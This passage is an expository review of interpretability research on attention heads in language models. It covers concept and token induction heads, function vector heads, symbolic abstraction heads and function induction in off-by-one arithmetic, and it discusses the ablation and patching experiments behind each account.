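If a model loses its token heads but can still copy meanings, it should reproduce what a passage says but not its exact wording. Feucht and colleagues repeated a passage in the prompt, removed the top 32 token heads (about 3% of the heads in Llama-2-7b) and let the model continue. The intact model copied the passage exactly. Without those heads, Llama-2-7b changed "in many cases have caught myself borrowing" to "I have caught myself many times borrowing", and kept most of the rest of the sentence but reordered it.

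The same thing can happen with code. Given a four-line loop that keeps every second item of a list, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line version that does the same job. Llama-2-7b's one-line version did something different.

Other results look less like paraphrase. Given a numbered list of ten English words, Llama-3-8b copied the words without their numbers and Llama-2-7b began using them in sentences. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b reproduced none of them. Pythia also lost much of the literary sentence's meaning, though it stayed closer to the original when Feucht and colleagues removed only 16 heads and supplied more of the opening.

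These are individual samples, so they don't show how often paraphrasing happens. They show that the model can still copy meaning in some way, but not that concept heads are responsible. The list experiments are better evidence for the role of concept heads because they remove the concept heads themselves.

### Moving a meaning between languages

If concept heads carry meanings, their outputs should convey the same meanings when the model is writing in another language. Feucht and colleagues tested this using two translation prompts with five example pairs each. In one, Llama-2-7b translates "niño", Spanish for "child", into Italian. In the other, it translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. They saved the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of the first prompt and inserted them at the end of the second, repeating this for each new token.

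The model then output "孩子", the Chinese word for "child". The meaning came from the first prompt and the language from the second. If the heads had carried the Italian answer, the patch should have produced Italian.

Patching had the strongest effect with the top 80 heads, the same number at which ablation best separated translation from nonsense copying. In the talk slides *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) reports that patching 80 heads produced the transferred meaning almost 40% of the time. The patch worked about as well as could be expected, since the model's ordinary accuracy at translating Japanese into Chinese is close to that. The scoring was fairly lenient, because an answer counted if it contained an accepted translation or formed part of one.

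The result is evidence that several languages can use the same representation, but not that it works equally well for all of them. The models were trained mostly on English, and Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the shared representations are probably biased towards it. The patch also worked less well from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one.

### How concept heads relate to FV heads

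Concept heads and FV heads overlap. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also has by far the highest FV score. Across all heads, the two scores have a weak positive correlation in every model. Ablation doesn't separate them well either, because removing FV heads also hurts translation and the other tasks that exact copying can't solve.

Patching shows that function vector (FV) heads and concept heads have different effects. Feucht and colleagues took head outputs from a prompt for translating French into English and inserted them into a prompt for translating German into Russian. When they patched FV heads, the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. When they patched concept heads, it usually translated the French word into Russian.

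So translation seems to need both FV heads, which help to set the output language, and concept heads, which supply the word's meaning. The same combination could explain the antonym lists. Concept heads would bring forward the meaning of the listed word, FV heads would signal that the task is to give an opposite, and later layers would produce the answer. This would account for answers that appear nowhere in the prompt, which copying alone has trouble explaining.

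The evidence is stronger for the concept heads' role than for the FV heads' role. FV patching from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model answer in Italian. The successful transfer was into English, the main language of the models' training data. Some of that effect could come from disrupting the signal for Russian, which would let the model default to English.

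Despite the similar names, the concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues represent a relation such as "antonym", while concept induction heads carry the meaning of a particular word such as "child".

### Arithmetic with meanings

The weights of concept heads can also reveal the meaning stored in a model's activations. Multiplying an activation x by a head's value matrix V and output matrix O gives OVx, which is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that position. Adding the product OV over the top 80 concept heads gives a single matrix called a concept lens:

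L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

The word "cardinals" can mean birds, Catholic clergy or a sports team, and Llama-2-7b splits it into "card" and "inals". When Feucht and colleagues applied the lens to the activation at "inals" and converted the result into words, they got ones related to whichever meaning the prompt called for. The meaning of the whole word was therefore available at its last token, where concept heads tend to attend.

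Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the lens to test a well-known idea about word vectors. If a consistent difference separates capitals from their countries, then

Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing

Each word was placed after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and its vector was taken from the residual stream at the word's last token. The arithmetic counted as correct if the vector nearest to the result, among all the words in the task, was the right one. Accuracy was 47% with the raw residual stream and 80% with the concept lens. For capital cities, accuracy with the concept lens was as good as the model's five-shot accuracy.

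They built a token lens from the top 80 token heads in the same way. It worked best for some changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance ≈ dancing. Both lenses could make nouns plural, but only the token lens could add an "s" to verbs. This makes sense, because "cows" means something different from "cow", while "searches" differs from "search" mainly in grammar. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, the specialised lenses were no better than a lens built from every head in the model.

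Opposites failed, for the same reason that a function vector for antonyms can't be a simple offset.

The word "subspaces" in the paper's title is slightly generous, because a true projection onto a subspace would discard some dimensions entirely, and neither lens does. Keeping only the strongest 256 of the 4,096 dimensions gave about the same accuracy, so the useful information is in fairly few dimensions. But as Feucht notes in the slides, removing the other dimensions didn't improve the results, which it should have done if they contained only irrelevant information. All of this work used Llama-2-7b, so it is unclear whether other models have the same structure.

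### Evidence from other models

The four models in the dual-route study all have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study can't show at what size concept heads first appear or whether they get stronger as models grow. The training snapshots don't help, since they follow two models of almost the same size.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) later found concept heads in a smaller model while testing whether abstract learning depends on exact copying. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on general text. One trained normally, while the other received no training signal for tokens that an induction head could have predicted, meaning any token that completed a pair already seen in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

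The method greatly weakened copying. After 5,000 training steps, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, and the altered model with 13.3%. A third model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal alone can't explain the difference.

Şahin and colleagues report that concept heads and FV heads still developed in the altered model. The altered model averaged 6.1% accuracy on eight word-translation tasks, compared with 4.3% for the normal model. Both scores are very low, but they provide no evidence that translation depends on learning to copy exactly. This fits the idea of two routes, though the altered model could still copy to some extent, and the main comparison used one training run for each model.

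*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) adapted the distinction to pronouns in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. In a typical prompt, a technician thought he had been having a bad day, and a customer felt energetic because she had slept deeply. The prompt then mentions the technician again and leaves a gap for the pronoun. Copying the latest pronoun gives "she", while retrieving the link between the technician and "he" gives the right answer.

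In OLMo-2-1B, removing the 11 heads that best carried this link lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 0.07. Removing such heads also lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-7B, but in Llama-3.1-8B it lowered accuracy only from 1.00 to 0.96, no more than removing random heads did. The two routes also seemed to compete, since removing a single head that copied the latest pronoun in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90.

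Trinley and colleagues call the first group concept induction heads, but their test differs from the dual-route study's. "He" and "she" are single tokens, so they have no second token that could show whether a head copies a whole word. A head could pass by tracking which pronoun belongs to which person, without copying a word's meaning. The result for OLMo-2-1B is therefore good evidence that a small model can do more than repeat the latest match, but weaker evidence that it has concept heads like those in Llama-2-7b.

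## The case that some heads work with abstract symbols

Concept induction heads can explain how a model copies a word's meaning, but models can also continue patterns that don't depend on meaning. For example, after seeing "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", a capable model completes "ks ^ ixe ^" with "ks". The fragments are arbitrary, so only their arrangement matters. Each example has the form ABA, where A and B are roles that any token can fill. If the examples had the form ABB, the answer would be "ixe".

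*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models solve this task in three stages. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers mark a token with its role, symbolic induction heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads in late layers turn that role back into a token. The main tests used Llama-3.1 70B, which answered 95% of prompts correctly after two examples.

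A token induction head would help little here. At the last caret, it would copy a token that followed an earlier caret, but the right answer, "ks", has appeared only once, after a line break. In an ABB prompt, the right answer, "ixe", does follow an earlier caret, but so do four wrong answers.

### The three stages

Symbol abstraction heads act at the third item of each example. In "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", the query at the third item represents the token "iac", so it matches the key at the first item. Yang and colleagues propose that the value at the first item carries only the token's place in the example, whereas in a copying head it would carry the token itself. The head's output then marks the third item as "same as the first", which is role A. In "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", the third item matches the second instead, so the same token gets role B.

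The idea comes from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose attention values are learned vectors that don't depend on the input tokens. Its output can therefore reflect only which tokens match. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary transformers learn something similar.

Symbolic induction heads act at the last caret, where the model has to answer. They attend to the third item of each example and collect its role. In the ABA prompt both third items have role A, so the heads predict A.

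Retrieval heads also act at the last caret. Each head's query represents the predicted role, the head attends to the token with that role in the unfinished line, and its value supplies that token, "ks". This requires the model to have already linked "ks" to A and "ixe" to B. Yang and colleagues assume that it does so by adding a vector for the role to the residual stream at each token, much as Feng and Steinhardt proposed for linking people or objects to their attributes. Elsewhere, "retrieval head" usually means a head that copies information from a long context, as in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026).

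| Head | Query | Key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Token | Token | Place in the example | Role of the token |
| Symbolic induction | Place in the example | Place in the example | Role | Role that comes next |
| Retrieval | Predicted role | Role | Token | Token that fills the role |

The heads in the second row seem to find the corresponding slot in each example, rather than match the role just before it as the name "induction" suggests. Rules ABA and ABB can't distinguish these possibilities, because the role before the third item is always B. Yang and colleagues therefore used three four-item rules, AABA, ABCB and ABCC, and compared the heads' queries and keys across positions. The similarities between queries had a correlation of 0.63 with the pattern expected if they represent place in the example, and 0.33 with the pattern expected if they represent the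 preceding role. For keys, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.29.

### Changing the role but not the token

To find these heads, the researchers needed to change a token's role while keeping the token the same. They used pairs of prompts like these, with slashes here in place of line breaks:

| Prompt | Text | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^ | ABA | ks |
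| 2 | ilege ^ iac ^ iac / yi ^ ptest ^ ptest / ixe ^ ks ^ | ABB | ks |

The third items are "iac" and "ptest" in both prompts, but they have role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. The right answer is "ks" both times. The test for a symbol abstraction head is a form of activation patching:

1. The model reads prompt 2, and the researcher saves the head's output at the two third items.
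2. The model reads prompt 1, and the researcher inserts the saved outputs at the same two positions.
3. If the outputs carry only tokens, the patch should change nothing, because the tokens are the same. If they carry roles, the model should now treat the examples as ABB and move towards "ixe".

Since "ixe" is the right answer to neither prompt, the patch can't simply have transferred an answer from prompt 2.

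The test for symbolic induction heads uses the same prompts but patches heads at the last caret. A head that already carries the answer token has "ks" in both runs, so patching it should do nothing, whereas patching a head that carries the predicted role should push the model towards "ixe".

For retrieval heads, the comparison is reversed. Both prompts follow ABA, so the predicted role is A in both, but the second ends in "ixe ^ ks ^", which makes its answer "ixe". Only a head that carries the token should change the result.

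The score for each head measures how far the patch moves the model from the original answer towards the expected one. With ℓ for a logit before the patch and ℓ′ for a logit after it,

s = [ℓ′(ixe) − ℓ′(ks)] − [ℓ(ixe) − ℓ(ks)]

Suppose that "ks" has a logit of 14 and "ixe" a logit of 11 before the patch, and that the logits become 13 and 12.5 afterwards (invented numbers). The score is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. The patch moves the model a long way towards "ixe", but the model would still answer "ks".

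In Llama-3.1 70B, the strongest symbol abstraction head scored roughly 0.5, the strongest symbolic induction head about 1, and the strongest retrieval head about 1.2. A score of 0.5 means that the odds of "ixe" against "ks" rise by a factor of only about 1.6, so each stage probably depends on several heads.

### Results in Llama-3.1 70B

Only a small share of the model's 5,120 heads had scores reliably above zero, and they appeared in the expected order. Patches that changed roles worked in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the last caret. Patches that changed tokens worked in later layers, also at the last caret.

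The heads also attended to the positions the account predicts. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first in ABA examples and to the second in ABB examples. Symbolic induction heads attended from the last caret to the third items. Retrieval heads attended to the first item of the unfinished line when the rule was ABA and to the second when it was ABB. The pattern was clearer in the second example than in the first for the first two kinds of head.

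Yang and colleagues then applied representational similarity analysis, the method behind Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors, to prompts that varied the roles and the tokens separately. The table shows how well the similarities between the heads' outputs correlated with the patterns expected for roles and for tokens.

| Head | Correlation with the role pattern | Correlation with the token pattern |
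|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs match the proposed functions, but the symbol abstraction heads clearly keep some information about the token, and Yang and colleagues saw traces of it in the symbolic induction heads. To check whether part of each output was more abstract, they trained a linear classifier to tell ABA from ABB and tested it on prompts made of entirely different tokens. The classifier was right about 98% of the time for both kinds of head. Some part of the output therefore encodes the role in the same way for different tokens, though this doesn't show that later layers use only that part.

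Yang and colleagues concluded in the earlier version of their paper that the model probably carries out the three stages approximately. They suggested that the leftover token information might help explain why language models reason better about some content than about other content with the same logical form. In the later version, they leave open whether the symbolic process is exact or approximate.

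The evidence from queries and keys fits the account less well. Symbol abstraction heads are supposed to match tokens, but their keys correlated at only 0.22 with the token pattern, compared with 0.62 for the role pattern. The measurement used the first two items of each example, which are always in the order A, B, so the high role score may just mean that the keys encode position.

The link with performance is modest. The outputs of symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.63 with the role pattern on prompts the model got right and 0.49 on prompts it got wrong. For symbol abstraction heads, the difference was smaller (0.52 versus 0.47). Both differences were statistically significant.

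Ablation gave a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues removed the heads of each kind in order, starting with the highest score, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. In one control, they instead removed the lowest-scoring head from the same layer as each head in the list, and in another they removed random heads. In both cases they had to remove almost all the model's heads before performance collapsed to the same extent. This is good evidence that the model needs the high-scoring heads for the task. But the experiment measured only ABA and ABB prompts, so it doesn't show whether removing the heads would also damage unrelated abilities.

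### Token induction heads and function vectors

Olsson and colleagues proposed that ordinary induction heads might also match loosely, so symbolic induction heads could be token induction heads doing a harder task. To test this, Yang and colleagues compared each head's token induction score with its symbolic induction score. The correlation was 0.11, or 0.13 in the earlier version. They conclude that the two kinds of head are separate. A low correlation across thousands of heads makes it unlikely that the two kinds are generally the same, but a few heads could still score well on both.

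By contrast, symbolic induction scores correlated with function vector (FV) scores at 0.86 (0.82 in the earlier version), and Yang and colleagues infer that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are essentially the same. Both kinds are in middle layers and attend mainly to the last item of each example.

If so, the three-stage account might also explain where function vectors come from. Todd and colleagues did not show how FV heads get the task information. Yang and colleagues think this information is a prediction about roles, which the heads make by comparing the examples.

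They tested this by also computing FV scores at the third item of each example instead of at the end of the prompt.

| Where the FV score is measured | Correlation with symbol abstraction score | Correlation with symbolic induction score |
|---|---|---|
| Third item of each example | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| End of the prompt | 0.06 | 0.86 |

These results suggest that symbol abstraction heads first compute the relation within each example, and that symbolic induction heads then combine their outputs into a function vector. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of contributions from individual examples.

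However, the correlation of 0.86 is less surprising because both scores measure which heads can change the answer to the same task when patched at the same position. Yang and colleagues calculated the FV scores they used in this comparison on ABA and ABB prompts, whereas Todd and colleagues averaged over many different tasks. The result shows that symbolic induction heads produce the function vector for this task, but not that the heads that trigger translation or name capitals also work with roles.

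### Letter strings and word pairs

Yang and colleagues extended the patching tests to two kinds of analogy in the same model. One version of the letter-string task replaces the last letter with its successor. The examples might turn [i j k] into [i j l] and [b c d] into [b c e], and the model then has to turn [w x y] into [w x z]. The other version replaces the first letter with its predecessor, so [j k l] becomes [i k l].

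The results "i j l" and "i k l" have the same first and last letters, but "l" is the new letter in the successor version and "i" is the new letter in the predecessor version. The researchers could therefore patch the outputs at "i" and "l" to change the relation without changing the letters. If the patch from a predecessor prompt works, the model should turn [w x y] into [v x y]. Llama-3.1 70B originally solved 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems.

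The verbal task works in a similar way, with pairs of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons:

| Relation | Examples | Unfinished pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | impoverished : poor, courageous : brave | lazy : | idle |
| Antonym | rich : poor, fearful : brave | energetic : | idle |

Patching from the synonym prompt into the antonym prompt should make the model output a synonym of "energetic", such as "active". The model's accuracy was 77.0% for synonyms and 88.4% for antonyms. It only had to rank the right word above the one from the other relation, so guessing would give 50%.

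Both tasks showed the same arrangement, with the three kinds of head in early, middle and late layers. But the heads themselves were often different, as the correlations between their scores show:

| Scores compared | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Synonym and antonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
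| ABA/ABB task and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ABA/ABB task and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Letter strings and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

Symbolic induction heads overlap moderately between tasks, while symbol abstraction heads hardly overlap at all. Heads with high scores for synonyms tended to have low scores for antonyms (a correlation of −0.63), which is particularly hard to reconcile with a single general mechanism. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tasks share a high-level strategy but use partly specialised heads.

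The analogies also require more than retrieval. The unfinished line "w x y" doesn't contain "z", so a retrieval head can't supply it. In the letter-string task, the MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests the model first fetches "y" and then changes it to "z".

The term "symbol" fits less precisely when the task uses word pairs. Patching at "poor" can show that a head encodes whether the word is a synonym or an antonym of the word before it. This is information about the task, which Todd et al. and Hendel et al. can explain without calling it a variable.

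### Off-by-one addition

Heads also seem to apply induction to something other than tokens in arithmetic. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums with answers that were one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asked for "3+3=". A model that has learned to add one answers 7 instead of 6. All six models could do the task to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 14B were almost perfect with eight. None of the examples had the same answer as the final sum, so the models couldn't copy the answer from them.

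The researchers traced the computation in Gemma-2 9B with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one component's effect on another. They propose these steps:

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the early layers work out the ordinary answer, 2.
2. At the "3" that follows, previous-token heads attend back to the "=" and register that the answer differs from the expected one.
3. At the last "=" in the prompt, function induction heads attend to the earlier answers, collect this information and write "+1" to the residual stream.
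4. Consolidation heads in the last two layers help to settle the final answer, 7.

This has the same structure as the token induction circuit, but instead of copying a token, these heads output an operation whose result depends on the new sum.

Ye and colleagues' ablation is more specific than Yang and colleagues'. They replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the same heads' outputs on ordinary sums. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary answer 100% of the time, so the intervention removed the off-by-one shift without causing general damage. Replacing six random heads had little effect. Zero and mean ablation of the function induction heads gave the same result as the original replacement.

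To see what each head contributes, the researchers added its output to the model's run on a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head promoted the next number (here, 4), another suppressed the original number (3), and another promoted all larger digits. The combined output of nine heads produced the full "+1" effect.

The circuit is incomplete, however. Ye and colleagues measured the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the off-by-one answer. This was 7.17 on ordinary sums, −1.26 on off-by-one sums and 0.56 when they knocked out everything except the circuit. They report that the circuit recovers 78.4% of the change:

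(7.17 − 0.56) / (7.17 + 1.26) = 0.784

But 0.56 is positive, so on average the circuit alone still slightly favours the ordinary answer. Adding six more heads raised the figure to 89%, although two of them don't fit any of the proposed groups.

Ablating the same function induction heads also reduced accuracy on four other tasks: off-by-two addition, multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, a cipher that shifts letters by two, and addition in base 8. These tasks all involve a shift of some kind, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism covers other functions. The model also did poorly when the shift depended on a condition. In base 8, it failed to make the full adjustment in over 80% of the sums that needed one.

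In Llama-2 7B, the function induction heads (layers 29 to 31) did not overlap with the ten strongest FV heads (layers 9 to 16). This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that symbolic induction heads and FV heads are nearly the same. But Ye and colleagues took their FV heads from Todd and colleagues' general ranking, which could omit a head that matters a great deal for off-by-one addition. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads may be a late-layer kind of FV head that becomes active only in tasks with several steps.

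### How much one pattern task can establish

Yang and colleagues argue that their results conflict with the view of language models as "stochastic parrots", which merely reproduce statistical patterns. They also argue that models may acquire abstract reasoning only by developing some form of symbol processing. These conclusions are broad, but most of the detailed evidence comes from a task with two rules, two roles and three items.

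The task is well chosen because random tokens prevent the model from relying on familiar associations, and psychologists have used the same kind of rule to study abstraction in people, including infants. The patching test changes a token's role while keeping the token the same, so its result is hard to explain as ordinary copying.

But the roles in this task are the same as positions. A is always the first item and B is always the second, so "the role is A" could mean "copy the first item". A model that learned to choose between two slots would pass all the main tests. This is compatible with the three-stage account, which builds roles from positions. Yang and colleagues define symbol processing by two properties: a role has the same representation whatever fills it, and it points to content stored elsewhere. A pointer to a slot can have both properties, even in a model that can't form nested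 structures or handle many variables. The ABA and ABB patterns don't test those abilities.

The order of the stages is also weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it first appears. Any circuit that learns from examples has to read them, then combine the information in them, and then produce an answer. Early, middle and late heads are therefore partly to be expected in the analogy tasks, even if each task has its own mechanism. The weak correlations between the symbol abstraction heads in different tasks leave open the possibility of separate mechanisms.

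Solving the task doesn't require all three stages. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) found that small networks trained on a similar task form symbol abstraction heads but apply the rule in another way. The evidence for the full sequence is broader in pretrained models, since Yang and colleagues found all three kinds of head in most of the 12 other models they tested.

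Success on artificial sequences does not always depend on abstract heads either. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating token induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. Yang and colleagues ablated only the three kinds of head they identified, so the low correlation is their main evidence that token induction heads play a different part in the ABA task. The case for role-based computation is strong on that task, but extending it to reasoning in general still requires tests in which the same heads handle new rules with more roles than there are fixed slots to copy from.

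## Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

Crosbie and Shutova found that few-shot accuracy falls when a model loses its token induction heads, and Todd and colleagues found that the output of function vector (FV) heads can make a model perform a task without examples. Neither study compared the two kinds of head in the same test. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in twelve models (seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B). They concluded that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on FV heads, especially in larger models, and that induction heads matter much less than earlier work had suggested.

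### Little overlap but a clear correlation

Yin and Steinhardt defined a model's induction heads as the top 2% of heads by induction score, and its FV heads as the top 2% by FV score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five. Induction heads were mostly in early-middle layers, and FV heads were slightly deeper.

In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5% is a single head. Zero overlap means little in the smallest model, Pythia 70M, because 2% of its 48 heads is only one head.

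Although the overlap is small, the two scores are correlated. In most models, the FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were at a similar level for FV score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank of roughly 50 to 100, just outside the top group. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score is therefore likely to remove many of the FV heads too.

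### Ablation with exclusion

For the ablation experiments, Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to compute FV scores and 19 other tasks to measure few-shot accuracy. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the effects of the two ablations became more similar, and the sets of FV and induction heads they removed overlapped more.

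To separate the two kinds, they introduced ablation with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score and took the next one in the ranking instead. When removing FV heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. Here is an invented example in which a researcher removes three induction heads:

| Head | Rank by induction score | In the top 2% by FV score? | Ordinary ablation | Ablation with exclusion |
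|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | No | Removed | Removed |
| B | 2 | Yes | Removed | Kept |
| C | 3 | No | Removed | Removed |
| D | 4 | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| E | 5 | No | Kept | Removed |

Suppose ordinary ablation lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.50, while ablation with exclusion and ablation of three random heads each lower it only to 0.67. Each ablation removes three heads, so the difference isn't due to the number removed. Most of the drop under ordinary ablation came from removing B, which is both an FV head and an induction head.

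The results followed this pattern. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads with exclusion lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads with exclusion still caused a large drop in accuracy, and the gap between the two ablations grew with model size. In Pythia 70M, removing either kind of head had a similar effect.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads like B. This could explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova and of *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, since neither study excluded FV heads from its induction ablations. But Yin and Steinhardt didn't rerun those experiments with FV heads excluded, so the explanation is an inference.

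### The opposite result for token-loss difference

In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads with exclusion reduced token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as models got larger. In models below 160 million parameters, neither ablation had a significantly different effect from removing random heads. This is surprising because Olsson and colleagues had traced almost all of the token-loss difference in their small models without MLPs to induction heads.

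Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusions differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure. Kapl, Maile and colleagues found the same split in models they trained themselves (*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, 2026). Their main comparison used three models with a reference size of 3 billion parameters: an ordinary transformer, one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training, and one that reused a block of layers within each forward pass. In all three, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads hurt token-loss difference more. They trained only one model of each type, so the differences between the types are less certain than the pattern all three share.

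Kapl and colleagues also measured how the damage varied with a token's position when they removed 9% of the heads. The damage from removing FV heads levelled off after the early part of the text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. This helps explain the split, since equal damage to early and late tokens cancels out in token-loss difference. In this invented example, losses are in nats:

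| Heads removed | Rise in loss at token 50 | Rise in loss at token 500 | Change in token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 0.50 | 0.52 | −0.02 |
| Induction heads | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

Here, removing FV heads does more damage at both positions than removing induction heads, but it barely changes the token-loss difference. Similarly, in the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, FV heads remained more important for predicting late tokens, even though removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important for late tokens.

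Şahin and colleagues found further evidence that token-loss difference mainly tracks copying. In their normal 1-billion-parameter model, the measure jumped early in training, but it got worse in the altered model, which was not trained to predict tokens that induction could predict. When they counted only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the jump disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly.

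### Limits of the comparison

FV scores are closer than induction scores to what the ablations measure, because they reflect a head's effect on few-shot answers, while induction scores reflect only its attention. This makes it less surprising that removing the heads with high FV scores reduces few-shot accuracy more. Scoring and testing the heads on separate tasks shows that the effect carries over to new tasks, but it doesn't remove this difference between the scores.

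Exclusion also spares only the top 2% of heads of the other kind. Removing 20% of 1,024 heads removes about 205, so the "induction" group still contains many heads with fairly high FV scores. If anything, this makes the small effect that removing the group has on accuracy more convincing. But the FV heads removed with exclusion can also have fairly high induction scores, so this ablation doesn't isolate FV heads that do no induction.

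The remaining heads may also compensate for the missing ones. Removing induction heads with exclusion leaves in place the heads that rank highly on both scores, and these might do whatever copying the tasks require. The result shows that larger models can still do the tasks without their purer induction heads when their FV heads are intact, but it doesn't rule out that copying contributes.

Averaging across tasks could also make the effect of induction heads hard to see if they matter mainly for tasks that Yin and Steinhardt class as extractive, where the model has to pick the answer out of the input. Only three of the 19 tasks in Kapl and colleagues' version of the test are of this kind: naming an organisation in a sentence, finding the animal among three items, and choosing the first of five items.

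Copying can also help with tasks that are not classed as extractive. If a task has only a few possible answers, the right one often appears in the examples. Şahin and colleagues therefore tested their two models on 34 tasks, once with ordinary examples and once with examples whose answers always differed from the correct answer to the question. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Normal model: ordinary examples | Normal model: answer excluded | Altered model: ordinary examples | Altered model: answer excluded |
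|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6 | 15.1 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Three sentence-level tasks | 39.2 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 18.1 |

On the sentence-level tasks, the normal model lost most of its accuracy when the examples didn't contain the answer, so much of that accuracy seems to have come from repeating answers from the examples. This fits Crosbie and Shutova's results, since the correct label always appeared in their prompts.

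*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognising the possible labels and learning which label goes with which text. Heads get a high FV score mainly for helping with the second skill, but few-shot accuracy depends on both.

Even on simple pattern tasks, removing induction heads doesn't always hurt performance. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing three induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B improved its performance on repetition, recursion and centre-embedding. But Crosbie and Shutova saw large drops on the same kinds of task when they removed about ten heads from Llama-3-8B. The effect may therefore depend on how many heads researchers remove or how they remove them.

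### Heads that work against the right answer

Removing a group of heads shows only their combined effect, which can be small even if the individual heads have large effects. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found an example in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to infer rules about pairs of digits, such as labelling a pair A if the digits add up to more than 7 and B otherwise.

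Wang selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer depended on the labels in the examples, then tested them by changing the rule while keeping the final question the same. Some heads ("writers") moved the model towards the right label, and others ("cancellers") moved it away. Zero-ablating the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

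In the smallest model, the two groups almost balanced on one of the rule families. The table shows how removing them changed the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one:

| Heads removed | Average change (nats) |
|---|---|
| Eight writers | −0.25 |
| Six cancellers | +0.29 |
| Both groups | 0.00 |

A researcher who removed only the combined group might wrongly conclude that these heads did nothing. The same mistake could apply to the induction heads that seem no more important than random ones, although Wang didn't test this. The candidates also may not be FV heads in Yin and Steinhardt's sense, because Wang selected them differently.

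The practical effect is also modest. Removing the cancellers in this case raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4% on a task with only two possible answers. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points across the six settings. Roles also depend on the task. One group suppressed the right answer on a digit rule but supported it on antonyms.

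### How the two kinds of head develop

Yin and Steinhardt measured both scores at eight points during the training of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. FV heads appeared around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training.

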